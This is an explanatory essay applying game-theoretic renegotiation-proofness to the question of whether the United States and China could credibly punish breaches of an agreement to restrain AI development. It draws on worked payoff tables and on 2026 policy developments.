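# Renegotiation-proofness and the credibility of punishing breaches of AI restraint

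## What stands behind an agreement to hold back AI development?

Renegotiation-proofness is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It applies to agreements that the parties have to enforce themselves, usually by threatening to harm whoever breaks them. Such an agreement is renegotiation-proof if, when the time comes to carry out the threat, the two parties would not both prefer to drop it.

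Economists developed the concept of renegotiation-proofness in the 1980s for long-running relationships in general, and it closely fits one problem in AI policy. Suppose that two powers, in practice the United States and China, agree on restraint, meaning that each keeps its AI development within set limits. They agree because racing, in which each develops AI as fast as it can without limits, endangers both. Each warns that it will go back to racing if the other cheats. If one does cheat, the injured side (the one that kept the agreement) must decide whether to resume the racing that both wanted to avoid, and the violator would be glad to talk it out of doing so.

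No outside body can enforce an agreement between the United States and China to hold back AI development. A firm can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, and a court can seize the supplier's assets. But the International Court of Justice can hear a case only against a state that has accepted its jurisdiction, and a state that wins there has to turn to the UN Security Council for enforcement, where the United States and China each hold a veto. So an agreement between them can rest only on what each expects the other to do after a breach. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, so cheating must be easy enough to detect and bring consequences serious enough to deter it. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can handle detection, but the injured side has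 to punish the breach itself.

### The game played once

A small example shows the difficulty. Two sides, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Four letters stand for these payoffs. T = 4 is what a side gets by racing alone, C = 3 is what each gets when both restrain, R = 1 is what each gets when both race, and S = 0 goes to a side that restrains while the other races. The numbers are invented. What they encode is an ordering: a lead is worth having, a two-sided race is bad for everybody, and being left behind is worse still. (Whether that last part holds for AI is open to dispute, and a good deal turns on it.)

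If the two sides play only once, both race. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates restraining. The same is true for B. Both sides therefore get 1, although they could have had 3 each by restraining. Economists call such an outcome Pareto-dominated because another available outcome is better for both.

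This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people close to AI development describe their own situation in these terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to both labs and countries, because everybody may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His remark covers the right-hand column of the table, where the other side races. The left-hand column is a harder problem for a treaty, because a side gains by racing even when it is certain that the other will hold back.

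### What repetition changes

States deal with each other more than once. If the same two sides face the same payoff table repeatedly, each can base its choice on what the other did before, and a side that cheats for a payoff of 4 may be punished for it later.

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a side puts on the next period relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after that. A payoff of x in every period, starting now, is worth a total of x/(1 − δ) today.

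The simplest strategy that uses the future as a threat is grim trigger: restrain until anybody breaches the agreement, and after that race for ever. Suppose both sides follow it. A side that goes on restraining gets 3 in every period. A side that cheats gets 4 once and then 1 in every later period, because the other side races from then on and the best reply to racing is to race. Restraint is at least as good if

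3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, which holds when δ is at least 1/3. The general condition is δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R). A side that cheats gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later period, so only a very impatient side would cheat.

δ can fall below one third even when both sides are patient, because it also includes the chance that anything will still be at stake next period, and a period lasts as long as the injured side needs to notice a breach and respond. If each side weighs next year at 0.9 of this one, grim trigger deters even a breach that would stay hidden for ten years, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. If there is also an even chance each year that the contest ends, the yearly weight falls to 0.45. Grim trigger then still deters a breach that would stay hidden for one year, but not one that would stay hidden for two, because 0.45² is about 0.2.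 Repetition is therefore less reassuring if AI will settle the balance of power within a few years than if the rivalry will be long.

A threat must also be one that the side making it would carry out. A state could threaten to wreck the world economy, its own included, over any breach. If the threat worked, it would never be tested, and on paper the agreement would hold. But carrying it out after a breach would hurt the state and gain it nothing, so a sensible opponent would ignore the threat. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a requirement that rules out such bluffs, called subgame perfection. A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, after any history of play, including one in which somebody has cheated.

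Grim trigger passes this test. Before any breach, neither side gains by cheating as long as δ is at least 1/3. After a breach, each side expects the other to race forever, and a side that restrained itself alone would get 0 instead of 1, so the injured side races out of self-interest. For many purposes, economists consider this enough to call the threat credible.

### The temptation to forgive

The word "alone" in that definition matters because, after a breach, both sides can gain by changing course together. With δ at 0.9, carrying on with grim trigger gives each side 1 in every period, worth 10 in total. Agreeing to treat the breach as over and return to restraint gives each side 3 in every period, worth 30. The payoffs in the table haven't changed and the two countries can talk to each other, so it's hard to see why they would carry on with the punishment.

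A would-be violator can work out the payoffs in advance. Keeping the agreement is worth 30, cheating and then facing a permanent race is worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, and cheating and then being forgiven is worth 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31. Greater patience doesn't remove the temptation, because a forgiven cheat comes out exactly 1 ahead at every value of δ. The threat of a race fails because carrying it out would be so bad for both sides. The injured side can't fix this by announcing that it will forgive only once, because after the next breach both sides will face the same future as now and have just as good a reason to go back to 3 each.

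This argument assumes that forgiveness is certain, but deterrence may need only a little doubt about that. At δ = 0.9, a potential violator gains nothing by cheating if it sees at least a one-in-eighteen chance that the race will go ahead and continue forever. At δ = 0.5, the chance has to be one in two, and it also has to be higher if the punishment is shorter. Disputes do escalate, and leaders who have just caught a rival cheating may not stop to calculate whether forgiveness would serve them better.

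The other objection is that the argument undercuts itself. If everybody expects forgiveness, restraint is not self-enforcing in the first place, and the two sides have no reliable payoff of 3 each to return to. The formal definitions of renegotiation-proofness are attempts to specify what the two sides can sensibly agree to return to, given that it must survive the same temptation.

Talk of "credible threats" tends to conflate two questions: whether the injured side would race, taking the violator's behaviour as given, and whether the two sides would agree to cancel the punishment. In the running example, the injured side would race if it decided alone, but it would also sign a deal to call the race off. With different payoffs, the threat could fail without any deal, because a government that thought a two-sided race more dangerous than falling behind would not race even against a violator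 that refused to stop. The two problems also need different remedies. Giving the injured side more to gain from racing may ensure that it would race on its own, but both sides would still have a reason to make a deal as long as they would gain more by returning to restraint.

### Where the United States and China stand in December 2026

No agreement to hold back AI development exists yet. China and the United States have only made arrangements to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, they agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both appear as a single item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which also covers tariffs. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.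 ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the visit, though analysts in the article thought the working-level contacts were worth having.

In a speech, Bessent said the two sides expected to use the dialogue before the next summit to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a report on the same speech, noted that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

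Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026) and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The most specific result, which Bessent described a day later, was that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This restricts how the two countries use AI but not what they build, and as of November 28 neither had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).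 Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 in Miami.

So there is no limit on development for either side to break, but demand for one is growing, and much of it comes from the companies in the race. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Fudan University's analysis stressed that a pause would be conditional on laboratories in several countries stopping together, subject to verification, and would not be viable without both the United States and China. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. They did not ask anyone to slow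 down yet. The signatories also disagree among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quoted one Google employee who thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but who signed because having a plan is better than panicking.

Politicians and executives followed. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to coordinate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed starting with independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating within democracies, and finally attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should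 police itself at all when the plan comes from the head of the company that is winning.

These people mean different things by slowing down. IFP, an American think tank, would set thresholds for automated AI research and shift resources elsewhere once a company crosses one, which might still leave AI improving much faster than it does today. It also wants the US government to use the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Wagman would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that require both to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants the United States to coordinate with China while maintaining export controls.

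China may be reluctant to accept that combination. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States use the threat of throttling to bring about a mutual deal. That threat is meant to get China to sign, and doesn't settle how either side would respond if the other signed and then cheated. When that response is being decided, the dialogue and the incident channel would help the two governments clear up a misunderstanding, but would also make it easier for them to agree to call off a punishment.

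## Once cheating is found, would the injured side gain by racing again?

The running example assumes that a government prefers a two-sided race (R) to being left behind (S). But a government that has just caught its rival cheating may think that two reckless AI programmes would be worse than one.

We leave aside for now any deal to forgive the breach and assume that the violator will keep racing whatever happens. The injured side can either race too or continue its restraint, and its threat to race is credible only if racing would leave it better off.

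### What racing again is worth

The running example simply assumes its payoffs, while *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives them from things a government might care about. Two countries, one some months ahead of the other, agree to pause and to pay for monitoring. Each then either keeps to the pause or secretly advances. If only one advances, the monitors may find out in time, and the injured side then chooses whether to restart its own programme or continue waiting. The game ends with that choice, so the violator cannot call off its programme in response, and there is no later round.

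A country in this game values survival at Y = 1 and full control over what happens afterwards at a further Z = 4. Its share of control, χ, is one half if both countries pause or both race. If only one races, it gets all the control and the other gets none. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A catastrophe would eliminate the value of both survival and control. Its probability is p₀ = 0.1 if neither country races, p₁ = 0.2 if one does and p₂ = 0.4 if both do.

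| Outcome for one country | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone (T) | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both restrain (C) | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It restrains while the other races (S) | (1 − p₁)Y − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The order is the same as in the running example, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma. After a timely discovery, restarting gives the injured side R and waiting gives it S. Rearranging R > S produces Gan's condition for a credible response:

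(1 − p₂)χZ > extra cost of developing + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left-hand term is the control that the injured side wins back by racing, multiplied by the chance that the world survives the race. The right-hand term is the extra expense plus the extra risk to the world's survival. With the baseline numbers, the left is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the injured side would gain by racing again.

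Imperfect monitoring can deter cheating if the injured side would respond by racing again. A side that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time and 1.0 if the other side notices and restarts. Complying gives it 2.5, which is at least as good as cheating on average once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. If the injured side would rather wait than restart, the cheat gets 3.2 whether or not it is caught, so even perfect monitoring would not deter it.

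### Where the temptation outlasts the threat

Gan says that no evidence guides the values of Y and Z, and treats the other national values as illustrative too. The important question is therefore how far these values can change before the answer does.

If p₁ stays at 0.2 while the two-sided race becomes more dangerous (p₂ rises), R falls, but S stays at 0.6 because a country that waits faces only one racer. R and S are equal when 3(1 − p₂) = 1.4, or p₂ is about 0.53. Above that, the injured side does better by doing nothing.

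One might hope that a race this dangerous would frighten off the violator too. It doesn't, because a violator that expects no answer expects to race alone. It compares T with C, and p₂ appears in neither. Cheating goes on paying until p₁, the risk from a single racer, reaches 0.34. With everything else at the baseline, the two risks can combine in four ways:

| p₁ | p₂ | T | C | R | S | Does unanswered cheating pay? | Would the injured side race? |
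|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | no | no |

The problem arises in the row with risks of 0.2 and 0.6. There, each country much prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each would gain by cheating, and neither would respond to the other's cheating by racing. Game theorists call this a game of chicken.

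With these values, two powers would be in this position only if the second racer added a lot of danger. If p₁ is 0.2, the second racer must add about 33 percentage points of risk, and even if p₁ is just under 0.34, it must add 24. If it added none, so that p₁ = p₂, the threat to race would stay credible up to a risk of 70 percent, well above the level at which cheating stops being tempting.

If governments value survival more, the problem arises at lower risks. With the baseline probabilities, the right-hand side of the condition reaches 1.2 at Y = 3, and when Y is higher than that, the injured side prefers to wait. A government still gains by cheating until Y reaches 8. Since Z is 4, a government that values survival between three quarters as much and twice as much as control would cheat if it expected no response, and would not respond if the other side cheated. A government could plausibly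 have such preferences.

A weak position has a similar effect. At the baseline, a country that expects to end up with less than a third of the control in a contested race gains nothing by restarting. This matters most for a country that was already behind or has fallen behind because of the cheating. Gan makes restarting more attractive for such a country by assuming that a timely restart restores its full half share.

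S, the value of waiting, may also be higher than the game assumes. The game sets it low because the country that waits loses all control, but that doesn't clearly happen in Gan's own simulation. A follower that advances secretly from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that outperforms human experts in every field. If finishing first is what matters, the follower has less to gain by cheating and the leader has less reason to respond. The game fits better if even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the country holding it can use it against the other.

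### An agreement that is weakest at the start

The game's probabilities of catastrophe are much lower than those in the scenario behind it, which Gan adapts from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In that scenario, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent if both countries keep to a 36-month pause. If p₂ is 0.8, racing again is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while waiting is worth at least 0, even if the violator racing alone is as dangerous as both countries racing. The leader would therefore not respond to a breach, and Gan concludes that no amount of monitoring could deter one.

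The threat to race again becomes credible after 6.1 months, because both countries continue their safety research during the pause and a later race is less likely to end in disaster. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the threat alone can then sustain the agreement until month 10.4, when growth in computing power leaves too little time to respond to a secret advance. Something else would have to sustain the agreement for the first six months.

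The safety research that makes the pause worthwhile also makes the race worth returning to. Lower danger doesn't solve the problem either. In a version where full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25 percent risk and a race between the two countries carries 28 percent, the injured side would race from the first day. But the countries would gain so little by avoiding a race that they would stop paying for the agreement after 0.1 months at the baseline monitoring cost, or after 5.3 months at half that cost.

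These dates depend on the invented payoffs and aren't forecasts. They also depend on the game having only one round. A government that expected to face the same rival again might race now, even if that left it worse off, so that the rival would believe its next threat.

### When only the leader's progress is dangerous

The gap between the temptation to cheat and the threat to race in response arose because a second racer added danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead assume that danger depends only on the most capable system. They model two profit-seeking firms, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

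At every moment each side chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more capable side is at or below the threshold. Once that side is above it, both sides face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster ends all their profits, given that none has happened yet. The hazard never falls as the distance above the threshold grows. Racing means moving at speed 1. Restraint means that both sides move along the threshold at speed g, which is perfectly safe in the model.

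A side's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In a worked example, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2. If both sides speed up from g to 1, each side's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5. If one side speeds up alone, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α = 1.0. Each side has to weigh the extra growth against the effective hazard. The actual hazard may rise during a race, so the effective hazard is the constant rate that would give a race from the threshold the same value.

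The gains of 0.5 and 1.0 are the two cutoffs in the paper's main theorem, which covers strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, each side does better in a joint race than under joint restraint, and restraint cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1.0, both restraint and racing are equilibria. Above 1.0, restraint is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

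The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle range. Per unit of current profit, permanent restraint from the threshold is worth 0.40 to each side, and a permanent race is worth about 0.345. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then resumes, gets 0.340. So both sides would prefer mutual restraint, but each does better by racing if its rival will never slow down.

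Grim trigger also works in this case. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, permanent restraint is a subgame-perfect outcome exactly when each side values it at least as highly as a permanent race, and that the threat to race forever is enough to sustain restraint. The result needs no condition like the running example's δ ≥ 1/3, because in this version of the model each side sees the other's speed at every moment, so a violator doesn't get even one period of racing unopposed.

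When the hazard exceeds 1.0, the threat to race again is no longer credible. A leader at the threshold would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that always races, because the hazard it avoids outweighs the growth it gives up. A would-be violator has no reason to speed up alone either, since doing so adds 1.0 to its growth but exposes it to a hazard greater than 1.0. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the temptation to cheat disappears at the same point as the threat, so no threat is needed. In the chicken row of the table, by contrast, the threat had gone but the temptation remained.

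If a violator has pulled ahead, the injured side can also race to catch up without making matters worse, because a follower's progress doesn't raise the hazard. In the restraint equilibrium, a side that is behind always races until it draws level. The leader may wait for it, and does so immediately if the lead and the danger make waiting worthwhile.

The choice therefore depends heavily on how much danger a second racer adds, which the models don't settle. In Gan's simulation, unrestrained development by the leader alone carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Adding a racing follower raises this to 80 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger from both, and to 99 percent if the follower carries on to the end. A project that is years behind probably adds little danger, but one close to the front gives a disaster a second place to start and may also push both countries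 to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model excludes this last effect by fixing the speed at which the threshold rises.

A slow response weakens deterrence even if everyone believes it will come. Fudenberg and Koh model the delay by assuming that a new system stays hidden inside the lab for a fixed time before release. A violator can race unseen for that long while its rival keeps to speed g. Once the rival finds out, it races as promised, but the violator's lead is permanent because both now move at the same speed.

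In the middle range, restraint survives only if the lag is short enough, and a more dangerous technology allows a longer lag. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.09 units of time for a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9, roughly seven times as long. One unit of time is how long a racing side takes to add one unit of capability. Above the upper cutoff, restraint survives any lag, again because nobody wants to cheat, while below the lower cutoff it fails however short the lag is.

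Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within each company could shorten the lag. Their model probably understates the danger of hidden progress, because systems in it create no risk until they are released. An AI that a lab secretly uses for its own research could be dangerous well before then.

### If restraint is mainly a matter of trust

Some writers think that cheating to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, wouldn't benefit the cheater. The threat to race would then hardly matter. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the usual assumptions behind a race, which are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care most about their survival. They argue that racing is self-defeating on those assumptions. A rival would have reason to attack before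 the project was finished. The developer might lose control of a system stronger than any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge could dominate their own country.

They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather restrain if the other does and would race only if it expected the other to race. In the numbers of their example, both sides get 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table has the 2 and the 0 swapped, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the other side did and remove the dilemma.)

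Suppose a side believes the other will show restraint with probability q. Its average payoff is 10q if it restrains itself and 2q + (1 − q) if it races, so restraint is better if q is above one ninth. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, and that an agreement between rational states would be unlikely to need enforcement. They say the prospect of the conflict that a race would bring may be enough to enforce it.

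The figure is low largely because of the 10. The row with risks of 0.4 and 0.5 in the table above is also a trust dilemma, but there the same calculation requires q to be at least one half. In any trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it is sure the other will show restraint too, but how sure it has to be varies from case to case.

Some people in the industry describe their preferences this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and shows that such preferences may not be enough to make firms stop. In its model, two firms each decide when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when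 the other has stopped, and each is sure that the other is rational, both stop by a definite point.

If news of a stop travels slowly, however, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because whoever stops first falls behind while its rival carries on unaware and the danger keeps growing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a simpler version in which each firm would always stop if it knew that the other would, then add a chance that the rival will never stop. If each firm thinks this likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection can even make things worse when trust is moderate, because each firm then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

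A difference in capability can also take two countries out of the trust dilemma. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give each state a choice between pausing and racing, with a 15 percent chance of losing control if a racing state wins. They measure the cost of losing control in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, racing is the only stable outcome under their formulas if that cost is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

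The result is different when one state has enough of a lead to win 88 percent of the time if both behave alike. If the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers to pause even while the laggard races, and the laggard prefers to race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion. The laggard can cheat without fear that the leader will race in response. The leader tolerates this partly because a pause in the model slows a state down without stopping it, so the pausing leader still wins about 62 percent of the time. A leader that had stopped its programme entirely would have more reason to respond.

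The weakest point in the trust-dilemma view is that it requires both sides to see the same dilemma. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of being first. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the game is a prisoner's dilemma if that improvement, multiplied by the advantage of being first rather than second, exceeds the harm to both countries from a risky system. Otherwise, restraint is stable as long as both sides expect it. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent and that being first is worth 8 more than being second. The expected gain is 1.6. A government that puts the harm at 2 will hold back if its rival does, but one that puts it at 1 will cheat.

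Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments assess the situation the same way, and list differing perceptions as a limitation of their model. In their one-shot game, the injured side has no reason to hold back, because the shared danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the repeated version, they assume responding to cheating is worthwhile, but acknowledge that extra danger from a second accelerating country could change the strategies.

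Gan's payoffs show how the two complications combine. Suppose a relaxed government estimates the risk at 0.2 with one racer and 0.4 with two, while a worried government, looking at the same technology, estimates 0.4 and 0.7. The relaxed government would gain by cheating if the worried one didn't race in response. The worried government would never cheat, but it wouldn't respond to cheating by racing either, since by its own estimates racing is worth 0.1 and waiting 0.4. Only the relaxed government needs deterring, and the worried government, which would have to deter it, is the less willing of the two to race.

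Both governments in this example are rational, so knowing this about each other does little to build trust, though Katzke and Futerman mainly rely on such knowledge to build it. One of their own examples supports this. They imagine a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. A government that put the chance of losing control at 30 percent would hold back.

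Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. They may well be right, but it could rise much faster for one government than for the other, and they leave differing beliefs to future work. Public statements won't reliably show the difference, because a worried government that wants to deter cheating has a reason to sound readier to race than it is.

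The two governments could try to bring their estimates together by sharing evidence, but the effect would depend on what the evidence showed. Proof that a single unrestrained programme is likely to end in catastrophe would raise p₁ and remove the reason to cheat. If the evidence proved only that two racing programmes are far more dangerous than one, it would raise p₂ alone. The temptation to cheat would then be as strong as before, and the injured side would be less likely to respond by racing again.

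## What must a punishment be like to survive an offer to forgive?

An injured side that is willing to race may still be talked out of it. In the late 1980s, two pairs of economists independently worked out what a punishment needs to survive such talks. B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray called the property internal consistency. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, called it weak renegotiation-proofness, the name still used today.

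### Comparing an agreement with itself

In this theory, an agreement is a complete plan for what each side does at first and after every possible history of breaches. The part of the plan that applies from some point onward is called a continuation. Grim trigger has two continuations, permanent restraint and permanent racing.

An agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium and none of its continuations is worse for both sides than another. Both sides must already find every part of the plan credible, or it would not deter anyone. So if they are due to start one part when another would suit both better, they can agree to switch.

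Grim trigger does not survive an offer to forgive, because the permanent racing it prescribes after a breach is worse for both sides than the permanent restraint it prescribes otherwise. A shorter race fails too. With δ at 0.9, one period of racing followed by permanent restraint is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 to each side, while going straight back to restraint is worth 30.

One might try to rescue the race by following it with something that favours the injured side. But suppose that a punishment opens with a period in which both race. Whatever comes next must be worth at least 1 per period to each, since either side can secure that much by racing regardless. If it is worth more than 1 to both, both would rather skip the race and start on what comes next. (The exception is a sequel worth exactly 1 per period to the violator, who then has nothing to gain by skipping ahead.)

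Farrell and Maskin place their definition between two more extreme views of the past. On one view, a breach should have no effect on what the two sides do next because it is in the past, so no threat can work. Subgame perfection is close to the other extreme, since it allows a past breach to commit both sides to a future that both dislike. Under their definition, weak renegotiation-proofness, a breach can determine which of several continuations the two sides follow, but only if none of them is worse for both sides than another.

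A bad agreement can pass this test. A plan to race forever, whatever anyone does, passes easily because its only continuation is more racing.

### The lever and the reward

Farrell and Maskin also found a way to tell which agreements can pass without searching through every possible plan. Let v_A and v_B be the payoffs per period that the agreement gives to A and B, and suppose that A is the violator. They look for a pair of actions, a for A and b for B, to use during A's punishment. Writing g for a side's payoff in one period, the pair must satisfy two conditions:

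max_x g_A(x, b) < v_A

g_B(a, b) ≥ v_B

The first condition requires that the most A can get when B plays its punishing action b, whatever A itself does, be less than A gets under the agreement. The second requires that B do at least as well during the punishment as it did under the agreement. Another pair of actions must meet the same conditions with the roles reversed, for the case where B cheats. If both pairs exist, and each side's agreed payoff is more than it could secure on its own, the agreement's payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof when the two sides are patient enough.

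In the running example, the agreed payoffs are 3 and 3, and there are only four pairs of actions to test as a punishment for A, leaving out random choices.

| During A's punishment | Most A can get against B's action | Lever: below 3? | B's payoff | Reward: at least 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 1 | yes | 1 | no |
| Both restrain | 4 | no | 3 | yes |
| A races, B restrains | 4 | no | 0 | no |
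| A restrains, B races | 1 | yes | 4 | yes |

Only the punishment in the last row passes. After cheating, A restrains for a while as B races, and then both go back to restraint. This punishment phase is called a penance. B gets 4 during the penance instead of the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, so B refuses if A asks to end it early. A goes through with it because otherwise both would race, A would get 1, and the penance would start again.

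Mutual racing still plays a part in this plan, but a smaller one than in grim trigger. Both sides race in any period in which the violator refuses to do its penance, and they never have to agree to do so.

Ray (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof that the injured side has to gain straight away, and not just eventually. The proof takes the plan's harshest continuation for the violator or, if several are equally harsh, the one that is best for the injured side. This continuation can't leave the injured side with less than its agreed payoff, or both sides would prefer the original agreement. If its first period paid the injured side less than the whole phase does on average, the rest of the phase would be better still for the injured side. The violator could do no better in the rest, or both sides would skip ahead to it. The rest would then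 be at least as harsh and better for the injured side, which contradicts the choice of continuation. The lever follows from the same choice, because a violator that could get more by defying its harshest punishment would defy it in every period.

In terms of the four payoffs, the lever requires R < C and the reward requires T ≥ C. Every prisoner's dilemma satisfies both. The payoff that tempts one side to cheat, T, also makes the other side unwilling to forgive. Farrell and Maskin note that cooperation in this game therefore survives for the same discount factors as it would without renegotiation. In the running example, that means any δ of at least 1/3, the same as for grim trigger.

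In some other games, such as when two firms sell the same product and compete on price, it is hard to reward the injured party because the violator can undercut any price at which the injured firm would make money. Farrell and Maskin calculate that full collusion can then pass the test only if each firm's share of the joint profit is at least nearly a third. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker with different interests. The decision-maker could threaten never to listen again after one lie, but carrying out the threat would hurt both, so both would want to drop it. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the decision-maker cannot get the full benefit of honest advice and has to act partly as the expert would like. However, Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove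 that almost every game between two patient players has at least one weakly renegotiation-proof agreement that leaves no room for both to do better.

### What the test implies for AI restraint

If Gan's payoffs are treated as those of a repeated game, with a risk of 0.2 when one side races and 0.6 when both do, the agreement passes the lever and reward test, even though the threat to race was not credible on its own. Racing alone is worth 3.2 to the injured side, more than the 2.5 it gets from mutual restraint, and the violator can get at most 0.6 while the injured side races. The injured side is willing to race here only because it expects the violator to hold back. If the violator kept racing and the injured side stopped expecting it to comply, the threat would again not be credible.

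When the risks are 0.4 and 0.5, racing alone is worth only 2.2 and mutual restraint is worth 2.5, so nobody can provide the reward, but nobody is tempted to cheat either. The two sides can keep restraining without any punishment, and that plan is weakly renegotiation-proof.

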